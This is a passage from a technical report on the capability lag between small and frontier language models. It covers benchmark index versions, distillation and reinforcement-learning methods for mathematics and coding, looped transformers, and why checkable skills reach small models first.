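| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Replaced three saturated tests with office work, factual recall and physics | 50 at launch (GPT-5.2) |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | Dropped IFBench; harder agent tests | 61 in July (Claude Opus 5) |
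| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | New grading models | 66 on 1 September (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | Dropped GPQA Diamond; added long office projects; harder terminal tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 first when 4.2 launched |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | From October 2026 | Dropped four more tests; added harder coding and science | At least 36 in November |

The frontier scores for the first two versions come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the 61 from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and the 66 from Artificial Analysis' results for Claude Fable 5.1. The last figure, 36, is only a lower limit. It is the score Artificial Analysis listed in November for two cheaper closed models, Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, so the best model must have scored at least that.

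In July, Inkling Small had about two-thirds of the frontier's score, and by November it had at most slightly more than a third. The new version lowered models' scores by different proportions because it put more weight on work that Inkling Small can hardly do. Readers can recalculate the model's "high" score from its published results and the weights of version 5.0.1.

| Part of the index | Weight | Inkling Small | Points |
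|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 30.5% | 3.1 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 13.5% | 2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 36.7% | 1.8 |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 10% | 8.4% | 0.8 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 8.0% | 0.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 15% | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 4.1% | 0.2 |
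| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (terminal tasks) | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The points add up to 9.6, which rounds to the published 10. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts a rating into a percentage, so Inkling Small's rating of 770 becomes 13.5 per cent. The two programming tests and Terminal-Bench-Science make up 40 per cent of the index but together add only 0.3 points to Inkling Small's score. In July, the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a weight of 16 per cent, and Inkling Small's 55 per cent on it added almost 9 points. GPQA Diamond, which has since been removed from the index, added another 5.

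A benchmark can also saturate at the low end of the scale. A test on which weaker models score close to zero separates frontier models well, but it can't show whether one weak model is better than another or whether either is improving. Version 5 is therefore better for measuring frontier models than for measuring models that fit on a laptop.

Inkling Small is far too large to count as a small model, but the same thing happened to Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small. In August, Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its score of 52 was one point below those of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, and the frontier was then at 63. On version 5.0.2 of the index, Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20. Comparing its August score with another model's November score would give a badly wrong estimate of the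 gap between them.

A lag calculation should never mix scores from different versions of a benchmark. Raschka (2026) avoids this in *AA Intelligence Index*, where his gallery of models keeps a separate entry for each version and marks a model "N/A" if it has no version 5.0 score, even if it had a score on the previous version. Calculating a lag also requires scores for older frontier models on the new version. Until the publisher retests those models, the new version can be used to rank today's models but not to measure how many months apart they are.

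### A checklist for choosing tests

- Pick the tests before looking at the small model's scores, and choose them to match the work it will do. Someone who wants help with programming has little use for a physics score.
- Look at the frontier's score on each test. If it is above about 95 per cent, treat a small gap as no information. If the small model is below about 5 per cent, treat the test as too hard to measure its progress.
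- For each important skill, find a public test and a held-out one. If the small model is much further behind on the held-out test, use that result for planning until someone finds another explanation.
- Prefer scores from one tester who ran every model with the same software, token limit and number of attempts. Check the effort setting too, since it moved Inkling Small from 10 to 13.
- When a test is private, find out who hosted the model and whether the tester reproduced a known public score with the same set-up.
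- Write down the version and date of every index score, and only subtract dates for models scored on the same version.
- Work out the lag on each test separately before averaging anything. If the results range from two months to eight, report the range and name the tests at each end.

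## Mathematics and coding: how distillation moves them into small models

Contest mathematics and short programming problems are among the first skills to reach small models. On two widely used tests, the small models of early 2025 were three to five months behind the frontier. Because answers to both kinds of problem can be checked, developers have three ways to train a small model to solve them. They can fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions, have the stronger model correct its attempts token by token, or reward it for correct answers without any teacher. In the experiments below, all the students are small models except one with 70 billion parameters. Several of the teachers are far larger.

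### Training on a teacher's solutions

In the simplest method, developers give a large reasoning model a set of problems with known answers and collect its reasoning traces. A checker discards the traces that end in a wrong answer, and the student trains on the rest. At each position in a trace, the student predicts the next token from the problem and everything the teacher has written so far. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

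L = − Σₜ log P_student(yₜ | q, y₍<t₎)

Here q is the problem, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is the text before it. A teacher's token adds 0.11 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if the student gave it only 0.01. Most of the loss therefore comes from places where the student would have written something else.

This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works on a small budget. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 651 problems from a university mathematics competition in Kentucky. A second copy of R1 compared each answer with the official one and approved 594 solutions. The researchers then trained a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B by adding new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, using an Apple computer and about 12 GB of memory.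 The student's score on MATH-500 rose from 70.1 to 73.1 per cent. Its score on the competition problems rose more, from 64.7 to 69.4 per cent, but that score covers all 651 problems, so it seems to include some that the student trained on. After 200 training steps, the student's predictions on unseen solutions began to worsen, a sign that it was memorising the examples.

DeepSeek had used the same method on a much larger scale in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. AIME, in the table below, is an American school competition with 30 questions a year.

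| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 38.9 |

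R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, so the 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of its teacher. The comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less impressive than it looks, because neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 79.2.

Students had to be larger to beat GPT-4o at coding than at mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only half as high on LiveCodeBench, where the smallest student to beat GPT-4o had 7 billion parameters. The student's earlier training also mattered. With the same training samples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the slightly larger Llama student by five points on AIME but trailed it by two on LiveCodeBench.

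### Having the teacher correct the student's own writing

A student that trains only on its teacher's solutions gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, although it will have to do so once it works alone. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the solution. At each position, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

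L = Σₜ Σᵥ P_S(v | q, y₍<t₎) × log [P_S(v | q, y₍<t₎) ÷ P_T(v | q, y₍<t₎)]

P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and y is now the student's own text. The same loss also works on fixed text. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fixed text for models with under a billion parameters.

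The two losses penalise different faults. Suppose the teacher gives two good next steps a probability of 49.95 per cent each, and an error 0.1 per cent. One student gives all three the same probability. Another gives 98 per cent to the first good step and 1 per cent to each of the other two options. The table shows each student's penalty under each loss, excluding the part of the cross-entropy that no student can reduce.

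| Student | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly, so errs a third of the time | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Commits to one good step | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Cross-entropy favours a student that covers everything the teacher might write, whereas reverse KL favours one that rarely writes anything the teacher would not. A small model that can't reproduce all of its teacher's approaches may do better with reverse KL, which lets it settle on one approach that works.

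On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, so it suits developers who run the teacher themselves. They usually begin with the simpler method of training the student on the teacher's solutions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training students with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters first on solutions from larger models and then on their own writing, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images. In the experiments in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trains on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, then writes four answers to each of 50,000 prompts.

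### Rewarding correct answers without a teacher

Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher with a checker. The model tries each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

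Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct attempt gets an advantage A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single success among 16 gets +3.87, so a rare correct solution has a large effect. Training then increases the following quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

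The ratio ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the KL term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is the same and the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, and these are harder to find for a weak model. DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialised in mathematics from the start, reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Small models can therefore learn to reason without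 a teacher, but the result depends heavily on the starting model.

### What each method buys

The Qwen team ran the most direct comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on solutions from teacher models, then trained it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and coding questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU-hours |
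|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' solutions only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced larger gains than reinforcement learning on every test, in a tenth of the computing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this efficiency to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas a teacher model gives a correction at every token. R1 averaged nearly 8,800 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems, so a teacher could give thousands of corrections on an answer that would otherwise receive one reward.

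Only a developer that already has a teacher model gets this saving. The 1,800 hours cover this stage of the student's training and exclude the reinforcement learning that the teachers had already gone through. That helps explain why a developer with a strong large model can produce a family of small ones soon afterwards.

Qwen also claims that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 questions that the student answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent with distillation, but did not rise with reinforcement learning. The test has only 30 questions, so the gain was one question, as it was on AIME 2025. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence that distillation improved accuracy.

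By April 2025, better pre-training and this two-phase distillation had made much smaller models competitive. Qwen3-4B scored 73.8 on AIME 2024, slightly above the 72.6 of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student from three months earlier. On LiveCodeBench v5, Qwen3-4B scored 54.2 and the DeepSeek student scored 54.5.

### Why two experiments disagree about reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needs a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 and 57.2.

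*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than training on a teacher's solutions for models of several sizes, with the exception of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

DeepSeek's teacher was R1, with 671 billion parameters. The later experiments used much smaller teachers: a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning, or a 1.5-billion-parameter one for the smallest student. A student has less to gain from imitating a weaker teacher, whereas a model that learns from a checker isn't limited by a teacher's ability.

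The two studies also differed in their training data. Javaheri and colleagues used the same questions for both methods, which is the fairer way to compare the methods themselves. DeepSeek trained its distilled model on 800,000 samples but used a separate set of mathematics, coding and science questions for its reinforcement-learning run. DeepSeek's result therefore compares two complete training recipes, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

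The later experiments also used easier tests, including GSM8K and MATH-500, which leave little room for a strong teacher to make a difference. Even in DeepSeek's own experiment, the distilled model was only 2.7 points ahead on MATH-500, compared with 25.6 on AIME.

No experiment has changed only one of these conditions, so their separate effects are unknown. The teacher's strength seems the most likely main cause. Qwen's result doesn't resolve this, because its best-performing method was on-policy distillation, which Javaheri and colleagues did not test.

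Both sides expect combining distillation with reinforcement learning to work best. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone, although limited resources restricted their tests to models with up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation did more to increase the share of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but wrote that doing so could improve them substantially.

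### How small a student can be

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that student models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They often learned more from shorter, simpler solutions. Mixing long and short traces, or solutions from large and small teachers, worked better than training on long traces or large-teacher solutions alone.

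Somewhat larger students can have the same trouble. In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had each student judge how much of R1's trace it needed to solve a problem. They cut the trace at that point, let the student finish the solution, and kept the result for training only if the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.8 on four mathematics tests before training, 36.0 after training on full traces and 39.6 after training on the shortened ones. Qwen3-8B's averages were 47.5, 48.3 and 51.1. Because the students wrote the endings themselves, some of the gain may have come from training on familiar phrasing rather than from the shorter traces.

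Both models benefited from R1's worked steps, but training them on the dataset's reference answers instead made them worse, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's score to 25.5.

A distilled student also keeps some of its own habits. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) checked how likely the teacher and the original student would have been to write each sentence a distilled model produced. On average, more than 70 per cent of the sentences were of two types. Some were much more typical of the teacher than of the original student. Others were sentences that both models might have written and that distillation had made more likely. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the second type appeared more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, so distillation had apparently strengthened some unhelpful habits along with the useful ones.

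None of this sets a firm lower limit on model size. The Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025, having trained it first on varied solutions and then with reinforcement learning. By Weibo's own figures, it scored 80.3 on AIME 2024 and 74.4 on AIME 2025, while R1, a model more than 400 times its size, scored 79.8 and 70.0. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had scored 28.9 on AIME 2024 ten months earlier. Weibo put the training cost at $7,800, which excludes the cost of the models it built on. VibeThinker's starting model came from the Qwen2.5-Math family, one of whose members had memorised much of MATH-500, but AIME 2025 took place after that family's release. The result shows that a model small enough to run on a phone can be very good at contest mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence of ability at anything else.

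### Dating the lag in 2025

The scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* are detailed enough to date several cases of small models matching frontier models. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, and the LiveCodeBench v5 problems are from October 2024 to February 2025.

| Test and score | First frontier model | First small model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 65% | o1 (December 2024) | QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 3.0 |
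| AIME 2025, 70% | o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, 60% | o1 (December 2024) | QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, 65% | o3-mini (January 2025) | Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 2.9 |

These lags are sensitive to small differences in score. QwQ-32B scored 69.5 on AIME 2025, and half a point more would have cut the second lag to three months. On LiveCodeBench, o1 scored 63.9 and R1 scored 64.3. If either had reached 65, the last lag would have started earlier. The two small models came out after the AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench problems were public, whereas o1 came out before AIME 2025. Any contamination would therefore make the lags look too short.

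Qwen and DeepSeek give different AIME 2024 scores for o1, 74.3 and 79.2 per cent respectively, possibly because they quote different versions of the model. This affects the estimated lag for QwQ-32B, which scored 79.5 per cent. By DeepSeek's figure, QwQ-32B reached 79 per cent nearly three months after o1, but by Qwen's figure, R1 was the first model to reach that score and the lag was about six weeks.

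The lag also grows as the size limit falls. VibeThinker-1.5B passed 70 per cent on AIME 2025 about 11 months after o1, while the best model that fits on a gaming graphics card did so after 4.8 months. A smaller model may have passed that score before VibeThinker, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's smallest models had not come close to it by April 2025.

All these scores depend on long reasoning, which takes time and memory on a home user's computer. Qwen allowed up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME answer. Turning reasoning off gives faster answers but loses most of what distillation added. Qwen3-8B scored 76.0 on AIME 2024 with its reasoning mode on and 29.1 with it off. On LiveCodeBench v5, the scores were 57.5 and 22.8.

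### The best small models of late 2026

By August 2026 these tests had become too easy for small models, and Qwen had reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.3 on LiveCodeBench, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6. That score is not comparable with the 57.2 that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored in January 2025, because LiveCodeBench changes its problems over time.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, six months before Qwen3.8-27B came out. Six months is only a rough estimate of the lag at Opus's score of 88.8 per cent. The true lag would be longer if an earlier frontier model had already reached that score, and shorter if an earlier small model had, and either may be the case.

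The three-to-five-month lags from 2025 may not apply to harder replacement benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0, on which even the far larger Inkling Small scored only 1.5 per cent.

### Short problems and whole repositories

A LiveCodeBench problem gives the model all the information it needs, and the model answers with one program, which is graded with a set of tests. This makes such problems convenient for both distillation and reinforcement learning, and keeps each attempt short enough to repeat many times. Even on these problems, an average score can hide how much results vary with difficulty. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, R1 solved all of the easy ones, 83 per cent of the medium ones and 34 per cent of the hard ones.

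To work in a repository, the full collection of files that makes up a piece of software, a model has to find the relevant files, change several of them without breaking others, run the tests and respond to what goes wrong. This takes many steps, and the model can fail at any of them even if it writes individual functions well. Solutions to contest problems contain few examples of this work.

Qwen's training results suggest that models need separate practice at calling other programs and at solving mathematics and coding problems. After training Qwen3-32B on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning, the team trained it on a broader range of tasks. Its score on an in-house test of calling other programs rose from 63.3 to 85.5, but its coding score on LiveCodeBench fell from 68.4 to 65.7 and its mathematics score on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8 to 81.4. The team suspected that the broader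 training had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss.

The gap between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 is narrow on SWE-bench Verified but wide on PortBench, another sign that results on one coding test don't reliably predict results on another. A small model's LiveCodeBench score is a fair guide to how it will handle a self-contained function, but anyone who wants it to maintain a codebase should test it on a repository it has not seen.

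## Why checkable procedures transfer faster than broad competence

Distillation could in principle copy anything a teacher model can write down. Researchers have offered several explanations for why procedures, such as solving an equation, reach small models first. These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on skills that a program can't grade. Most of the experiments below used small models, many with under 10 billion parameters.

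### A checker filters the training data

A program that checks answers can turn an unreliable teacher model into a source of good examples. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem one time in ten. If it makes 16 attempts, it has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one right, and the program can find the correct answer with very little compute. If the task is to write a legal memo, an expert has to read all 16 attempts.

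This explains why developers can build huge training sets for mathematics and coding, but it doesn't show that student models learn more because the examples are correct. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that correctness mattered surprisingly little. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a program sorted them into 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then trained separate copies of several small models on each set.

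On five mathematics tests, the students trained only on wrong solutions were 97.7 per cent as accurate as those trained only on correct ones, and improved 94.7 per cent as much over the untrained model. The results were similar outside mathematics. The table gives average scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench under the standard cross-entropy loss.

| Student | Before training | Correct solutions only | Wrong solutions only |
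|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

The number of different problems hardly mattered either. Sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 problems worked about as well as sampling 4 solutions to each of 16,000. If a checker helped mainly by supplying correct answers to many different problems, both changes should have hurt the student models much more.

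A checker may still be essential for producing a good teacher, even if it matters much less for teaching the student. Qwen3-4B could write useful wrong solutions because it had learned from larger models. Those models had gone through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt.

### Students copy a way of working

Yu and colleagues think students mainly learn to organise what they already know into a long, step-by-step solution. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base only on problems each model had already answered correctly at least seven times out of eight, which left 444 and 643 problems respectively. This improved the models' scores on other problems about as much as training on 3,000 random ones, so learning new answers can't explain much of the gain.

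Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. GPQA Diamond offers four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2 before training, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer that could be scored. Training on correct solutions raised its score to 29.6, and training on wrong ones raised it to 31.5. Part of that gain probably came from learning to finish and present an answer, which wrong solutions teach just as well as correct ones.

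One arithmetic slip can give an otherwise sound solution a wrong answer, so the experiment also does not show that students can learn from bad reasoning. The solutions were fairly short, averaging 1,337 tokens, whereas R1 writes thousands for a competition problem. The teacher's mistakes might matter more in longer solutions.

Researchers once criticized student models for copying their teacher's manner of writing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models were competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little of the gap, except on tasks that closely resembled their training data. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and the researchers recommended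 building better base models instead.

By 2025, teachers such as R1 were writing out their reasoning, so a student that copied their style also copied a method. Base models had also seen far more mathematics and code in pre-training, which gave students more knowledge to use with that method. The 2023 result about facts has held up better. Yu and colleagues showed that a student can make better use of what it knows, but they did not show that it knows more.

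### One procedure serves many problems

A small model has limited room, so it gets more use out of storing a general method than a single fact. It can apply the method for finding a line's slope to every line, but a town's population is useful only for questions about that town.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) studied how 5 million pre-training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a training document had been given more or less weight. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematics questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer and tended to be the same across questions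 of the same type. Many of them demonstrated the procedure in worked steps or code.

Influence functions give approximate results, and 5 million documents are a small part of such models' training data. The reasoning questions were also easy, such as two-step arithmetic. A larger difficulty is that big models benefit from reusable procedures too. The argument explains a lag only if a large model also has room for facts that a small one has to drop. That is plausible, since a small model's capacity for facts is limited, but the study didn't compare models on this.

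### Computation in place of parameters

A small model can partly compensate for having fewer parameters by doing more computation per question, commonly by writing a longer reasoning trace. This is why Qwen3-8B did much better at contest mathematics with its reasoning mode on.

Looping is another way to add computation without making the model's file larger. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a stack of layers once, and every layer has its own parameters. A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers several times.

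Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this first on tiny models and artificial problems. One task was to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. A 12-layer model got every sum right, and a one-layer model got none right. Addition takes many steps, but they can all be the same step, and a one-layer model trained to use its layer 12 times scored 99.6 per cent with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters.

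They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. A four-layer model that ran its layers six times did as much computation per token. The last column shows the share of the gap between the four-layer and 24-layer models that looping closed.

| Type of test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run six times | 24 layers, run once | Gap closed |
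|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 52% |
| Answering from a given text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 61% |
| Mathematics word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 77% |
| Basic reasoning exercises | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 133% |

Looping helped most with reasoning exercises, on which the small looped model beat the large one. It helped least with recall, though only modestly less than with answering from a given text. However, a 12-layer model that repeated only its middle layers closed 94 per cent of the gap on recall and 62 per cent on mathematics. Both gaps were only about three points wide, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that the division between reasoning and recall always holds.

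#### How much a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the trade between passes and parameters. They trained 116 models that ran their middle layers one, two, four or eight times, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the model's error in predicting unseen text, N_once counts the parameters used once per token, N_loop counts those in the loop, r is the number of passes and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and the important one is the exponent φ. Each extra pass would be worth as much as a new set of layers if φ were 1, and nothing if φ were 0.

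The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes make the looped part count as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times its real size. A model with 410 million parameters, about half of them in the loop, therefore has roughly 600 million effective parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that the equivalent ordinary model has 580 million. But training the looped model takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters.

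A developer with a fixed training budget gets better text prediction from an ordinary model, but a laptop owner who is short of memory gets more from the looped one. Changing how information passes between loops raised the exponent to 0.65.

The formula describes text prediction, and the models' scores on factual tests followed the same trend. It provides no direct evidence about reasoning, because the models were too small to score meaningfully on the harder reasoning tests. More passes also stop helping much at some point. Nanbeige4.2-3B is an open-weight small model that runs its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that further passes barely helped and made training much slower.

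#### Inkling 2 Mini

Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, is a much stronger looped model. Its 24 layers form four blocks of six, and IT之家 reports that the middle two blocks run three times while the outer two run once, so each token makes 48 layer passes. Thinking Machines also cut the model down from a larger one that had 384 experts (the subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model) in each layer, keeping only the 128 used most.

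Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) states that looping improves reasoning but doesn't let the model store more facts. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the model scores about the same as others its size. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because removing two-thirds of the experts may also have removed facts.

The better evidence comes from a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. Extra loops improved its scores on two tests of working with long inputs, but not on AA-Omniscience or three other tests of knowledge. Without writing out any reasoning, it could handle tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it ran one loop, and tasks that take 37 seconds when it ran three. Its score on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as it had in training.

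These are a developer's own results, and they seem to conflict with those of Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped models recalled more facts than unlooped models of the same size. But Saunshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each design, so looping could affect what the model learned. Thinking Machines changed the number of passes in a finished model, which doesn't change its stored facts. Looping may help a very weak model absorb or retrieve some facts during training, but running a finished model for longer can't recover facts it hasn't stored.

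Looping also doesn't remove the need for long reasoning traces. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task to match the index score of Qwen3.8 27B, which wrote 110,000. Inkling 2 Mini was still faster because each token took far less computation. Thinking Machines found that its research version wrote fewer tokens as the number of loops rose, but this compares the model with itself, not with Qwen3.8 27B.

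### Recall and reasoning may use different weights

If facts and reasoning sat in the same parameters, removing some parameters should damage both equally. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured how sharply a model's average error across many texts rises when its weights shift in a given direction. The average rises sharply for directions the model uses for almost everything, and hardly at all for those it uses only to recite a particular passage.

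The researchers then removed the directions that had little effect on average. The models lost most of their ability to recite training text and became worse at recalling facts, but they answered questions from a given text and solved logic problems about as well as before.

Arithmetic suffered along with recall, which complicates classing mathematics as reasoning. Models seem to memorize some sums much as they memorize facts. A model's solution to a contest problem can still be correct if it writes out its steps or uses a calculator, but a small model that does well at mathematics may get a simple multiplication wrong.

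The experiment removed parts of finished models, and a small model trained from scratch might divide its parameters differently. But a similar pattern appears when a developer makes a smaller version of a large model. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, Inkling Small scored 89 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while Inkling, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 87. The smaller model did worse on factual knowledge and on agent tasks. It may have had better training, since it came out later, but that did not close the gap in factual knowledge.

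Agent tasks don't fit so neatly. They involve procedures, and yet Inkling Small trailed on them too.

### Or developers try harder where they can keep score

The rival explanation is that small models learn mathematics early because of how developers train them, not because mathematics is special. Developers train small models hardest on skills that can be checked automatically and that buyers can look up on a leaderboard. If they put the same effort into agent work or editing, small models might learn those skills just as fast.

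Qwen3-32B gives this some support. It became much better at calling other programs after Qwen trained it on a broader range of tasks, so its earlier weakness was at least partly a lack of practice.

Frontier developers also train hard on mathematics and coding, which moves the frontier further away. Effort can therefore explain the short lag only if developers of small models concentrate on checkable skills even more than frontier developers do. They may well, because a small developer with one model to promote has good reason to focus on a few well-known tests. Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B, which beat R1 on contest mathematics, looks like an example.

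Several of the experiments above also hold effort constant. Saunshi and colleagues gave every model the same ordinary text, with no checker and no extra mathematics practice, and looping still improved reasoning more than recall. Thinking Machines ran the same weights with more passes and saw gains on long inputs but none on facts. Since effort can't explain these differences, they show that some skills need fewer parameters than others, but not how many months of the lag this explains.

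The explanations come apart most clearly on skills that are procedural but hard to mark, such as restructuring a report or planning a project.

| Explanation | Predicted lag on such skills | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers filter the data | Long | A reliable way to grade the work |
| Students copy a way of working | Short | A strong teacher's examples, even unfiltered ones |
| One procedure serves many problems | Short | More worked examples in pre-training |
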